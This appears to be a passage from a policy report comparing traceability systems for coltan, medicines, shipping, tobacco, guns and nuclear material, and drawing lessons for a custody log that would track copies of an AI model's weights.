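In April 2024, M23 rebels captured the Congolese mines at Rubaya, which supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. UN experts say that Rwanda's army supports M23. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) reports that the rebels sent at least 150 tonnes of coltan, the ore of tantalum, to Rwanda in 2024, where it mixed with local production. The experts called this the most important contamination of the region's supply chains on record. The UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) adds that M23 later seized Nzibira too.

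Four traders in smuggled Rubaya coltan told Global Witness that it receives ITSCI tags (*Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?*, 2026). One smuggler said that staff from the exporting company attach them in Kigali, Rwanda, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed. ITSCI (2026) denied that officials have unlimited tags and said it issues them every two weeks, in numbers that match what each mine could plausibly produce. It also reported 184 incidents in 2025 involving implausible quantities or misused tags, 44 of them high-risk.

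These allegations rest largely on interviews with unnamed smugglers, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Testing the ore would provide better evidence, and German scientists have developed a test that compares a sample's chemistry with that of ore from known mines. Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use it, according to an expert who spoke to Global Witness, and has questioned its reliability. In August 2025, a body of neighbouring states set up a regional inquiry into smuggling despite Rwanda's opposition. *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says* quotes Rwanda's government spokeswoman as saying that the country has a "regulated and formalized mining sector".

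ITSCI has suspended six exporters for failing to show that they checked their suppliers, according to its 2026 trade statement. But Global Witness found that at least two suspended companies now work with a rival scheme, Better Mining, and that a third has applied. Better Mining denies that it has tagged ore from the conflict. Even so, suspension is a weak penalty if the exporter can buy tags from another scheme.

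A mine that uses two schemes at once can also make records unreliable. If it produces 10 tonnes a month, it could draw tags for 10 tonnes from each scheme, and both sets of records would look plausible. In 2025 ITSCI stopped supplying several mining companies that used more than one scheme until they agreed on controls. Similarly, if an AI developer logged some copies with one ledger holder and some with another, neither holder could check the total.

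A separate non-profit organisation has run ITSCI since May 2026. ITSCI (2025) described the change as a way to strengthen oversight through a new board of directors. It is too early to know whether the board has made the entries more accurate.

### Walmart's mangoes

Supporters of blockchain ledgers cite Walmart's food-tracing pilot more than any other success. In 2016 the company's food-safety team traced a packet of sliced mangoes from a shop back to the farm. By Walmart's account, this took 6 days, 18 hours and 26 minutes, because staff had to contact each company along the way. IBM then built a permissioned blockchain to hold the suppliers' records, and the same search took 2.2 seconds.

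That is about 266,000 times faster. The speed matters in a food poisoning outbreak because a shop that cannot tell which farm supplied the bad fruit has to throw away the fruit from every farm.

Most of the gain came from collecting the records beforehand, in one place and one format. An ordinary shared database would have been about as fast. The pilot measured how quickly Walmart could retrieve a record, not how often the record named the wrong farm. The suppliers were working with one of their largest customers and had little reason to falsify mango records. For Heron, a shared log could similarly cut the time needed to list every known custodian from days to seconds, which would help after a leak, but it would not help find the engineer's spare server.

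### What passes from seller to buyer of a medicine

US prescription medicines fall between these two cases. Most of the companies are honest, but counterfeiters have a strong motive to get into the supply chain. Several trade groups have measured the errors. The federal Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires every package to carry a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date.

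At each sale the seller sends two electronic documents. The transaction information identifies the product, the packages, the date, and the buyer and seller. In the transaction statement, the seller declares that it is an authorised company, that it bought from one, and that it has not knowingly shipped suspect medicine or supplied false information. The buyer is supposed to match the documents with the goods. Each company keeps its own records, so an investigator who wants a bottle's full history has to trace it back to the factory one owner at a time.

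According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a company that doubts a package can send its serial number to the manufacturer, which has 24 hours to respond. The response shows whether the manufacturer issued that number, but not whether the package is genuine. A counterfeiter can copy the number from one real package onto a thousand fakes, and each will pass until someone notices the repeats.

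Distributors handle too many bottles to scan each one, so they rely on aggregation. As the manufacturer packs a case of, say, 48 bottles, its packing line scans each bottle and records the serial numbers under the case's own number. The distributor scans only the case label and infers which 48 bottles are inside. One scan of a pallet holding 40 cases can stand for 1,920 bottles.

Now suppose that a factory worker takes a bottle out of the case for a quality check and replaces it without scanning the replacement. The record still lists the original bottle instead of the new one. The factory, the distributor and perhaps a second distributor pass on the record and vouch for it in good faith, because none of them opens the case. No one discovers the mistake until a pharmacy unpacks and scans the bottles.

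Files are easier to check because unpacking them doesn't damage them. If Heron's developer packed twelve checkpoints into one archive, the recipient could unpack it and hash each file. At 2 gigabytes a second, reading one 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes. Comparing only the hash of the whole archive would show that nobody had changed it on the way, but not that the developer had packed the right checkpoints.

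### How often the data is wrong

RAPS's *Experts worried about exceptions process handling* reports that before the law's 2023 deadline, the head of the software company LSPedia found errors in 10 per cent of the data its customers sent. Buyers were due to return any product whose data was wrong or missing, so this many errors could have kept medicines off the shelves.

In July 2024 an association of pharmacy chains warned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, that the industry was not ready. Accounts of its letter differ. According to RAPS, only 25 to 50 per cent of manufacturers were sending distributors accurate and complete data. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, applies the same range to the products that pharmacies received. The percentage of manufacturers could differ widely from the percentage of products, because a few large manufacturers make a large share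 of the products.

The Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), which represents distributors, later reported much better figures for the data its members received from manufacturers:

- In autumn 2024 about 75 per cent was accurate, measured by purchase order, an HDA official told Pharmaceutical Commerce (2025).
- In 2025 more than 93 per cent of purchase order lines were accurate, according to Healthcare Packaging.
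- By early June 2025 the median accuracy between trading partners was 98.5 per cent, counted by individual pieces, according to HDA.

The three numbers are based on different units, so they can't be treated as a single trend, but the improvement looks real. Even at 98.5 per cent, a distributor that received a million packages would have 15,000 with a data problem.

PDG's *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025), from an industry partnership that helps implement the law, reports that the share of distributors who routinely received complete data from at least 80 per cent of their suppliers rose from 4 to 93 per cent between June 2024 and September 2025. For pharmacies it rose from 24 to 70 per cent. By the end, every distributor surveyed was checking the data it received, but about four in ten pharmacies were not, a share that had barely changed. Pharmacy staff are the ones who finally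 open the cases, so they are best placed to catch a wrong inference.

The survey used companies' own reports, and the group of companies that answered changed from round to round. Only 15 companies, including two pharmacies, took part in all four rounds. The pharmacy figures are therefore the least reliable, though companies have little reason to claim they check less often than they do.

### Deadlines that moved

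The law required electronic tracing of every package by 27 November 2023. The FDA first allowed an extra year, then set separate deadlines for each part of the industry. Manufacturers had until 27 May 2025, distributors until 27 August and larger pharmacies until 27 November. Pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time employees had until 27 November 2026. In August 2026 the FDA gave these small pharmacies another year while it studies how the rules affect them (ArentFox Schiff, *A Refill on Relief*).

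The smallest pharmacies will therefore start four years late. The delay leaves a gap at the end of the chain, but the order of the deadlines made sense, because a distributor cannot pass on good data until manufacturers send it. According to PDG, distributors who met the FDA in June 2025 reported substantial progress in the month after the manufacturers' deadline. If the FDA had enforced the original date while one record in ten was wrong, patients would have suffered because of clerical errors.

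A custody log for weights would require a similar choice. If the cloud provider's servers refused to load any file without a valid log entry, Heron could go offline because someone mistyped a date. If they loaded such files anyway, staff would soon learn to ignore missing entries. The medicine rules suggest running the checks for a while without blocking anything, and starting with the developer, which creates the first entry.

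Regulators have also begun to check one company's records against another's. IntuitionLabs' *DSCSA EPCIS Exception Handling*, a software vendor's guide, describes what appears to be the FDA's first warning letter to a dispenser under the law, sent to a Texas medical spa in April 2026. The FDA had compared the spa's records with manufacturers' purchase records, which the spa could not control.

### When batches mix

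Some goods are mixed along the supply chain, and records can then track only totals. Once a trader has poured twenty bags of ore together to wash them, for example, nobody can tell which grain came from which mine. Under mass-balance accounting, a company may sell as approved only as much material as it bought approved, minus what it lost in processing.

Suppose a trader buys 10 tonnes of ore from approved mines and 30 tonnes from elsewhere, washes it all together and loses a fifth. The trader may sell 8 of the remaining 32 tonnes as approved, but on average only a quarter of the ore in those 8 tonnes came from approved mines. This may not matter to a buyer who wants to support good mines, because those mines sold their 10 tonnes either way, but it should matter a lot to one who wants no militia ore in its products.

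Auditors check the totals with a simple sum:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − losses = closing stock

Because washing losses vary, traders can use them to hide smuggled ore. If washing usually removes 10 to 30 per cent of the ore, a trader who starts with 10 tonnes could plausibly end up with 7 to 9. A trader left with 7 can add 2 tonnes of smuggled ore without raising suspicion.

Comparing totals is a crude check, but it can expose false tags even when every individual entry looks fine. Global Witness found false tagging at Nzibira by comparing the amount of tagged ore with what the mines could produce. The production figure has to come from someone other than the taggers. Congo's official production statistics would have been useless because the ministry compiled them from the tagging logbooks, so they would have matched the tagged total however much ore was falsely tagged.

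The same method has produced a less conclusive argument about Rwanda. ITSCI recorded 2,038 tonnes of coltan exports from the country in 2025, while other countries recorded 3,264 tonnes of imports from it. ITSCI argues that the increase in imports must have travelled outside its scheme, because its own figure fell by 13 per cent in a year when recorded imports rose by 12 per cent. That seems right about the increase, but it does not show that the 2,038 tonnes were free of smuggled ore, because a smaller total can still contain more smuggled ore than before.

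Settling the matter would take production figures for each mine. One industry expert told Global Witness in 2022 that Rwanda's formal mining concessions produced only 5 to 7 tonnes of coltan a month, though the country had exported between 1,000 and 2,400 tonnes a year since 2012. ITSCI said such claims rested on a misunderstanding of the types of ore and left out large amounts of mixed minerals. It considers figures for individual mines commercially confidential, and Rwanda does not publish them either.

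### Five kinds of failure

Traceability records fail in five ways, and each needs a different remedy. For each failure, the table lists the remedy that has worked best in physical trade and a counterpart for model weights.

| Failure | Example from physical goods | What helped | Counterpart for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Worker swaps a bottle without scanning it | Buyer checks the data against the goods and reports mismatches | Recipient's software hashes the file and compares it with the entry |
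| False entry | Official credits ore to an abandoned mine | Unannounced inspection, with penalties | Surprise search of an evaluator's servers and backups |
| Missing entry | Dispenser leaves out a purchase | Physical count, and comparison with the other party's records | Scan of storage devices, and comparison with the cloud provider's records |
| Tag parted from object | Smuggler puts a Rwandan tag on Congolese ore | Test of the object itself | Fresh hash each time a server loads the file |
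| Disputed handover | Case arrives one bottle short | Both parties count and sign on delivery | Both parties sign the hash after the transfer finishes |

Checking records for honest mistakes has better evidence behind it than the remedies for other kinds of bad records. US medicine data improved quickly once distributors checked it and deadlines approached, though nobody ran a comparison to separate the two effects. Checking should work even better for files, because software can compare hashes without anyone opening a case or reading a label.

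Tags separated from their goods are also an easier problem for files, because a hash, unlike a plastic tag, will not match the wrong object. But if a thief changes even one bit of Heron, the hash no longer matches, and recognising the altered copy requires a test of the model itself, like the chemical test for ore.

Signatures from both parties can settle a disputed handover when their interests conflict. The evaluator does not want to be held responsible for a file it never received, and the developer does not want the evaluator to deny receiving a file that was sent, so each has a reason to check before signing. Two signatures help less when the evaluator deletes Heron, because the developer gets nothing back to check.

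Inspections for false entries have to be unpredictable to the person making the entry. If one bag in a hundred has a false tag and inspectors test 300 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty. If a false tag earns a trader $500 and inspectors test one bag in fifty, the fine has to exceed $25,000 before cheating loses money on average. An official who earns $30 a month could not pay that, so the penalty has to fall on the exporter, and every scheme has to honour it.

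The same arithmetic limits how well penalties can protect weights. A cloud provider or an evaluator that hid a copy could lose its contracts with every developer, which are probably worth more to it than the copy. But an employee who stole Heron, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, could sell it for far more than any fine they could pay.

Missing entries remain the hardest to deal with. Inspectors who sample the log at random will never pick the engineer's copy of a41f, because the log doesn't list it. They have to start from the servers, listing the storage devices and searching each one for files that aren't in the log. A warehouse inspector does the same by walking along the shelves, but has the advantage that every crate takes up space somewhere in the building.

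## Who has held the ledger in other industries, and with what results?

Whether anyone checks the inventory against the record depends partly on who holds the record. A company has little reason to look for missing items if it would have to explain their absence, and an organisation that runs out of money stops looking.

Four industries have had different kinds of ledger holders. In container shipping, IBM and Maersk, then the world's largest container carrier, jointly owned a ledger called TradeLens. The European Union requires tobacco manufacturers to hire data firms to store tracing records. European drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacists run a shared database of medicine packs. In the United States, gun dealers keep their own sales records, and federal law forbids the government from building a central register from them.

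| | TradeLens | EU tobacco | European medicines | US firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote entries | Carriers, ports, terminals, customs offices | Manufacturers and distributors | Manufacturers when packing, pharmacies when dispensing | Licensed manufacturers, wholesalers and dealers |
| Who stored them | Carriers that ran a node, on IBM's technology | Data firms hired by manufacturers; one holds a copy of everything | A central hub and national databases | Each business; the government once a business closes |
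| Who paid | Maersk and IBM, with some customer fees | Tobacco manufacturers | Drug manufacturers | Businesses for records, taxpayers for traces |
| Who could read | Parties to a shipment | National authorities and the European Commission | Each company its own entries; authorities for set purposes | The business; the government one gun at a time |
| Who checked | Carriers that ran a node | Auditors paid by manufacturers | National medicines authorities | Federal inspectors |

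### A competitor's freight ledger

One container shipment can involve more than 40 organisations, and many of their documents still travel on paper. In *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption*, Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues (2022) quote a manager at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, who says some customs offices accept stamps only in black ink. If the brewer uses blue, the container sits in port at $150 a day until a new document arrives by post.

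Maersk and IBM announced TradeLens in 2018 as a permissioned blockchain for these documents and events such as a container's arrival at a terminal. Large carriers could run a node, which meant keeping a copy of the ledger and helping validate new entries. Each carrier had a separate channel, so rivals could not see its customers' data. Sensitive documents stayed on one node, and the ledger held only their hashes.

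TradeLens, IBM and Maersk's shipping blockchain, gave rival carriers decent technical protection against Maersk reading their data or rewriting their entries, but no share in the platform. CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* reports that after ten months only one other carrier had joined, Pacific International Lines, the world's 17th largest. Lars Jensen, a shipping analyst, said a group of large carriers had asked who would own the intellectual property and were told that Maersk and IBM would. The heads of two rivals, CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd, publicly dismissed the platform as unusable. Marvin Erdly, who ran TradeLens at IBM, conceded, "Without that network, we don't have a product."

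Maersk moved its part of the TradeLens venture into a separate company, GTD Solution, which had its own staff and systems and was supposed to treat Maersk like any other customer. An advisory board gave customers a say in data standards and product plans. Maersk's *CMA CGM and MSC to join TradeLens digital shipping platform* (2019) announced that two of the company's largest rivals would host data and validate transactions. But neither rival got a stake, and CoinDesk's *IBM, Maersk Finally Sign Up 2 Big Carriers for Shipping Blockchain* (2019) quotes an IBM spokeswoman as saying that IBM and Maersk remained "the sole owners".

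The changes seem to have worked for a while. According to IBM's *Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration* (2021), ten carriers were supplying data by June 2021, including five of the world's six largest. More than 300 organisations had joined, and the platform had processed 42 million container shipments. Seventeen months later, Maersk announced that the platform would close.

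### Why TradeLens closed

Maersk (2022) said that TradeLens closed because it had not achieved "full global industry collaboration" and so had not become commercially viable. People who have studied the closure disagree about whether governance or money mattered more.

*Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects* (Najati) draws on interviews with 12 experts in shipping, logistics and blockchain. Several said that companies did not want to share data with a profit-making platform and that there were disputes over who decided what. *Governing Within Semirigid Limits* (Hanisch, Goldsby and colleagues, 2025) examines a large logistics blockchain that later shut down. It found that conflicts over ownership, trust and growth had caused the blockchain to alternate between central and shared control.

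Distrust is hard to accept as the main cause, because it was at its worst in 2018, when TradeLens had signed up one rival, and TradeLens closed after most of the big ones had joined. Use was also still growing. ISG, a research and advisory firm, puts the final total at more than 70 million containers, up from 42 million in mid-2021. Najati's interviews also began in May 2023, after the outcome was known, and people tend to find governance failures in any project that has failed.

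The commercial explanation fits the timing better. Jovanovic and colleagues found that TradeLens expected to earn most of its money in the long run from applications built on the platform, but when they wrote, only three existed, and TradeLens had made all three. Najati reports that customers were unwilling to pay for the services, and ISG says smaller companies worried about the cost of connecting their systems.

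Still, a carrier that paid for TradeLens was paying a competitor, so its ownership probably made the money harder to raise. It may also have led carriers to join without relying much on the platform. Most likely, distrust slowed TradeLens early on and reduced its later income, and the owners then became unwilling to keep covering the losses.

Sharing control more widely from the start would have caused other problems. An IBM executive told CoinDesk that the choice was between flawed options. Jensen told Jovanovic and colleagues that if many carriers get a veto, a platform stops developing once it is good enough for some of them. INTTRA, an older booking system owned by several carriers, had run into this problem.

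Several of Maersk's rivals tried joint control anyway. The Loadstar's *Shipping lines terminals unveil digital Global Shipping Business Network* describes a consortium of carriers and port operators, including CMA CGM, which later joined TradeLens as well. The network, GSBN, is a not-for-profit and has outlived TradeLens. The shipping association BIMCO (2026) joined its board in September 2026. Its survival is a modest achievement, though, since companies still physically exchange more than 45 million paper bills of lading a year, according to BIMCO. These documents state what a carrier has taken on board and where it is going.

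The industry has since moved towards linking separate platforms. DCSA, a standards body that carriers founded, reports in *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust* (2026) that five providers adopted a common standard in June 2026, so a company can send an electronic bill to a customer on a different platform. This removes the need for everyone to trust one ledger holder. For Heron, it would also mean that, once again, no single holder could check the total number of copies.

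TradeLens was meant to store its hashes indefinitely, but it went offline a little over four years after it opened. A custody log that people plan to consult ten years after a model's release needs someone to pay for its servers until then.

### Tobacco companies and their record keepers

A tobacco company earns its money when it sells to a distributor, whether the cigarettes end up in a taxed shop or with a smuggler. In the 1990s, investigators and lawsuits exposed large-scale smuggling in which the major companies were complicit. An accurate tracing record could therefore expose a manufacturer to back taxes or a lawsuit.

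Under the World Health Organization's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, which came into force in 2018, each country that joins must control its own tracing system, and the country's obligations "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry".

*Tracking and tracing the tobacco industry*, by Gallagher, Gilmore and Eads, describes how Philip Morris International patented a pack-coding system called Codentify in the mid-2000s. In 2010 the company licensed the system for free to its three main competitors, and the four promoted it to governments together, partly through an association that often did not disclose its ties to them.

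In June 2016 Philip Morris sold Codentify to a technology company, Inexto, several of whose senior staff had worked for Philip Morris. Both companies described Inexto as independent, but leaked minutes from October and November 2017 show managers from all four tobacco companies meeting Inexto every month. One set of minutes includes the line "Further clarity is needed on how revenue independence will be achieved", which suggests that Inexto was not yet independent.

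The EU's tobacco tracking system started in May 2019. Each member state appoints a body to issue the unique codes printed on packs, and companies report each pack's movements. Two Commission officials explain in *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look* that the records run from the manufacturer to the last business before the shop, including deliveries to individual shops but not sales to smokers.

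Manufacturers choose and pay the firms that store this data, and they propose and pay the auditors who inspect those firms. The Commission must approve both the firms and the auditors. A separate database holds a copy of everything, so a storage firm that altered its own records would create a detectable mismatch.

### Seven of eight firms

Gallagher and colleagues searched company websites, industry documents and lobbying registers for links between the tobacco companies and the eight data firms that the Commission had approved. They found earlier business links for every firm except Zetes.

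Four of the eight firms were subsidiaries of Atos, so the eight belonged to five groups, four of which had links. The links varied in strength. Atos had helped to develop Codentify and promoted it in Asia. Dentsu, which runs the EU-wide database, had bought a company that said it had installed Codentify for all the major manufacturers. Movilizer had built a Codentify-compatible system for British American Tobacco. IBM's main link was a contribution to a Philip Morris research grant programme unrelated to tracing.

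Three of the five groups had therefore worked on the industry's tracing system, which is a serious concern even without the IBM case. The study does not show that any of them altered or withheld a record. Bloomberg Philanthropies' tobacco-control programme funds two of its authors, who work at the University of Bath, but the business links they list come largely from the companies' own material.

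The Commission's independence test allowed all this. A data firm could receive up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover from the tobacco sector over the previous two years, and up to 20 per cent a year after that. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion could earn almost €1 billion a year from tobacco when it applied, and almost €2 billion later. The test also barred directors who had held positions in the tobacco industry in the past five years, but it did not exclude firms that had built Codentify.

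The Commission did block one important industry proposal, a coding standard under which manufacturers would generate the codes for their own products. In November 2017 it ruled the standard legally unacceptable, because a manufacturer that issues its own codes would compromise the system's independence. The need for official approval did constrain the industry, even if the firms that passed had awkward histories.

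### Who controls the tobacco system

Members of the European Parliament have repeatedly asked whether these arrangements comply with the WHO protocol. One of them, Michèle Rivasi, objected that the Commission had given manufacturers several essential tracing tasks (Tobacco Reporter, *EU and WHO at loggerheads*). The Commission replied that it and national authorities "exercise full control over this system" (Tobacco Reporter, 2024). It saw no reason to change the design, citing independently generated codes, independently stored data and real-time access for enforcement. In another reply, it called the rules "fully in line" with the protocol (Tobacco Reporter, *Easy to lose track*).

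The disagreement is mostly about what control means. If it means the power to approve a data firm and read its records, the Commission has a good case. Gallagher and colleagues take it to include choosing and paying the firm, and by that definition the EU system falls short. Their reading seems closer to the protocol's purpose, because a contractor usually listens to whoever can decline to renew its contract.

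Dentsu's contract drew separate criticism. *Dentsu affair raises questions about European Commission's relations with tobacco industry* (2024), from the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, reports complaints in Parliament that the Commission had awarded the contract without a competitive tender and renewed it in December 2023 on the same terms. Members also complained that the minutes of meetings with Dentsu were heavily redacted, and that Dentsu had hired a former official from the Commission's health department. The Commission said it had followed all transparency rules.

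### Whether tobacco tracing has worked

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) is the official assessment of the law behind the EU's tobacco tracing system. According to Ward, in *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System*, the Commission credits tracing with "unprecedented visibility" of the legal supply chain and says it has probably helped to keep illicit trade falling.

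The evidence for the second claim is thin. The evaluation found "no significant change in the post-2019 slope in illicit trade", meaning that illicit trade fell about as fast after tracing began as before, as we would expect if tracing had made no difference. Tracing may also have offset some new pressure, such as better counterfeiting, but the Commission would need to show how strong that pressure was.

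A study by the accountancy firm KPMG for Philip Morris estimated that Europeans smoked more than 41 billion illicit cigarettes in 2025, up from 38.9 billion in 2024. It classed 18.3 billion of them as counterfeit. Philip Morris has an interest in emphasising counterfeits, because nobody can blame it for supplying them. But if the proportion is roughly right, much of the illicit market consists of packs that never entered the legal supply chain, and a record of legal packs can do little about them.

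ITSA, the association quoted in Ward's title, represents companies that make tax stamps. It wants governments to combine tracing codes with secure physical stamps and to take full control of critical functions. Its members would profit from this, so its forecast of the benefits deserves some scepticism. Its complaint that nobody has published objective information on how enforcement agencies use the data is easier to accept, because campaigners with no commercial interest say much the same.

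Joossens and Roman wrote *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations* for the Smoke Free Partnership, a tobacco-control group. They estimated that the system would have required 180 to 200 billion codes by the end of 2025. After six years of operation, they could find no report on its effectiveness and did not know whether all the relevant police forces could see the data. They suggested automatic warnings for unusual patterns, such as too many cigarettes going to shops near the border of a high-tax country. The April 2026 evaluation has since provided an official assessment, but apparently no public account of which investigations the data helped.

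### Medicine packs in Europe

European medicine verification also depends on manufacturers' money, but the manufacturers want it to work because counterfeits take sales from them and may injure patients.

Since February 2019, most prescription medicines in the EU have carried a square barcode with the same four details as a US package, including a serial number. The manufacturer uploads these details to a central hub, which passes them to national databases. When dispensing a pack, the pharmacist scans it to check the serial number and mark it as used. If the number has been copied onto other packs, every scan after the first raises an alert.

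Wholesalers scan packs in certain higher-risk cases, such as returns, but do not have to record every sale. The database therefore shows where a pack started and ended, but often not who held it in between. This is a weaker custody record than the US medicine system is meant to produce, but the database gives the pharmacist an answer within seconds.

A non-profit organisation founded by associations of manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacists and parallel traders runs the hub, and similar national bodies run the databases. EU law requires manufacturers to pay for the system. Pharmacies and wholesalers can join the governing bodies for free, but they buy their own scanners and software. National authorities supervise the databases and may take up to a third of the seats on the boards that run them.

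Each company owns the entries it creates in the medicine databases. The organisation that runs a database may not look through the full history of entries without the owners' permission, except to investigate a suspected fake. Authorities may read the data to supervise the system, investigate fakes, handle reimbursement, or study the safety and use of medicines. These rules let a pharmacy chain scan a pack without showing a manufacturer how much of a competitor's product it sells. AI developers would probably want similar rules before recording in a shared ledger how many checkpoints they keep.

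False alerts were the biggest problem in the early weeks, when they ran at several per cent of scans. They later fell well below one per cent. Some manufacturers had not uploaded their data, some pharmacists scanned the same pack twice, and some scanners garbled the codes because their keyboard settings were wrong. Several countries let pharmacists dispense medicines despite an alert while companies corrected these faults, a period Ireland called "use and learn".

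Even a low rate of false alerts produces a lot of work. At 100 million scans a week, one false alert per thousand scans means 100,000 investigations. If ten packs that week are fake, investigators must check about 10,000 alerts to find each one. At those odds, staff soon start to assume that every alert is a mistake.

The system has still caught fakes. In October 2023 the European Medicines Agency warned of counterfeit pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic at wholesalers in the EU and Britain. The packs carried serial numbers copied from genuine packs, but scans showed the numbers were inactive. The agency had no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed any of the pens. The check worked as designed in this case, but one case cannot show how many counterfeiters the system has deterred, and fakes were already rare in legal pharmacies before 2019.

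### Guns traced one at a time

US law keeps the government from easily searching firearm records. Licensed manufacturers, wholesalers and dealers must record every gun they receive and sell. A 1986 law forbids federal regulations that would create a registry of guns or their owners, and Congress has also barred spending to centralize dealers' records. However, the government has kept a central register of machine guns, silencers and a few other types since 1934.

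When police recover a gun, they send its make, model and serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the gun, asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and asks the dealer who the customer was. Each business has 24 hours to answer, so a trace through three of them can take three days even if nobody is late. Some larger companies let ATF look up serial numbers electronically. ATF can complete an urgent trace within a day, but a routine one often takes a week or more.

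Firearms businesses that close send their records to ATF, which had accumulated more than 900 million by 2021. ATF scans the records as images but is not allowed to make them searchable by the buyer's name, so staff have to find the right dealer's file and page through it.

ATF handles more than half a million gun trace requests a year. For guns recovered between 2017 and 2021, roughly three-quarters of traces led to a known buyer. Others failed because police had misread the markings, someone had filed off the serial number, the gun was too old, or a record was missing. Spreading records across several businesses causes more failures. If a trace depends on three companies and each finds the right entry 95 per cent of the time, only 86 per cent of traces succeed.

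A completed trace identifies the first retail buyer. If that person later sold the gun privately, federal law usually requires no record of the sale, so the trail ends years before the crime. The equivalent for Heron would be a log with a signed entry for the evaluator's copy but no record of a copy the evaluator gave to someone else.

Supporters of the arrangement argue that a searchable list would expose millions of people who have done nothing wrong, because a future government could use it to confiscate guns and a thief could use it to find them. In 2022 California's justice department accidentally published personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons. When records are scattered, the government normally needs a particular gun before it can ask about its owner, which makes a sweep of all owners very difficult.

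Gun-control advocates reply that detectives can lose a lead because of the delays, which is a fair point. They also say that governments already keep searchable records of cars and houses, but that comparison is poor if the fear is confiscation, since few people expect a government to seize everyone's car.

Legal limits on a central record also need someone to enforce them. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that ATF had broken the rule by combining some closed businesses' electronic records on a single server. ATF deleted those records. The case supports the worry that temporary collections become permanent, but it also shows that an outside auditor can find one and get it removed.

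Checks on the dealers are fairly weak. ATF can normally make only one routine inspection of a dealer a year without a warrant, and many dealers go much longer between inspections. Congress has also stopped ATF from requiring dealers to count their stock. Dealers must report a lost or stolen gun within 48 hours of discovering the loss, but they may never discover it if they don't count their stock.

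### Tests for a ledger holder

If an AI developer proposed a company to hold the log for Heron, these four cases suggest first asking what that company would lose if the record were accurate. Manufacturers pay for both the tobacco system and the medicine system, so industry money alone does not explain why the tobacco system attracts so much more suspicion. A drug company gains when the record exposes a fake, while a tobacco company may lose when it exposes an oversupplied distributor. An AI developer gains when the log is used to find a thief, but may lose when it is used to check the developer's own conduct.

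Competitors also have to be willing to write to the ledger. TradeLens shows that even sound encryption and separate channels may not persuade them, because they also care about who owns the platform and who profits from it. A holder that belongs to one AI developer, or depends on one for most of its income, would probably meet the same resistance.

The power to compel entries can substitute for some of that willingness. Tobacco distributors, pharmacists and gun dealers record their transactions because the law requires it, whatever they think of the ledger holder. But these laws reach licensed businesses and miss private gun sellers and cigarette counterfeiters, and they don't make careless dealers careful. TradeLens could not compel anyone to take part, but it recruited most of the big carriers by offering them something useful. A custody log that helped developers find their own stray copies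 would have a similar appeal.

Independent checks work best when they happen as part of ordinary work. Each time a pharmacist scans a pack of medicine, the scan checks the manufacturer's entry, and the pharmacist has no reason to hide a mismatch. Browsers use a similar check when they require promises from more than one log to record a website's certificate. Audits are a weaker safeguard when the audited industry picks the auditor, as in the tobacco system. Gun dealers' records are less reliable because nobody regularly compares them with the stock, whereas nuclear inspectors regularly compare records with the actual uranium. The checker should be appointed by someone who wants to know about problems.

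The holder also needs secure funding. TradeLens was funded by owners who hoped to profit, and it closed when those hopes faded. Tobacco manufacturers have to pay for tracing, which makes the funding secure but also gives them a say in who stores the data and who audits it. A government could instead collect a compulsory fee from companies and appoint the data firm itself, which would keep the income steady without letting the companies choose their record keeper.

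The cases conflict most over whether to collect the records in one place. The EU holds a central copy of its tobacco data, updated in close to real time, but has published little evidence that investigators use it. American gun records are spread across thousands of shops and filing systems, yet police use them more than half a million times a year. An important difference is that a detective with a gun to trace has a specific question and an office to send it to. A custody log for AI would likewise need users with a reason to consult it and the authority to act on the answer.

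Central storage is still the only practical way to answer some questions, such as how many copies exist in total. The privacy objection to it is also weaker for AI weights than for guns, because the custodians would be a few dozen organisations instead of tens of millions of households. Developers would object that it puts their trade secrets at risk, but limiting who may read which records, as the medicine system does, is a better model for addressing that than scattering the records. American law makes a similar distinction by keeping a central register of machine guns but not of ordinary rifles.

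## What changes when the thing being tracked can be copied?

An inspector can check a gun dealer's books by counting the stock, because a rifle can be in only one place. If the books show 200 rifles and the racks hold 198, two are missing. The same is true of ore and medicine. They can't be copied, so whatever came in has either gone out or is still there. This property, conservation, lets an auditor compare a ledger with the physical world, but files lack it because they can be copied.

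Nuclear inspectors have developed this kind of check further than anyone else, so their system shows most clearly what the check requires and what a log of model weights would lack.

### Two missing kilograms of plutonium

The operator of a plutonium plant divides it into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals, often once a year, staff also measure everything inside. The difference between the books and the measurement is called material unaccounted for:

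(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − counted closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. The books show 90 kg, but staff find only 88 kg:

(100 + 20 − 30) − 88 = 2 kg

Reactors create plutonium and it slowly decays, so it is not perfectly conserved, but operators can calculate both effects and enter them in the books. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* allows for this by defining the two middle terms as all increases and all decreases.

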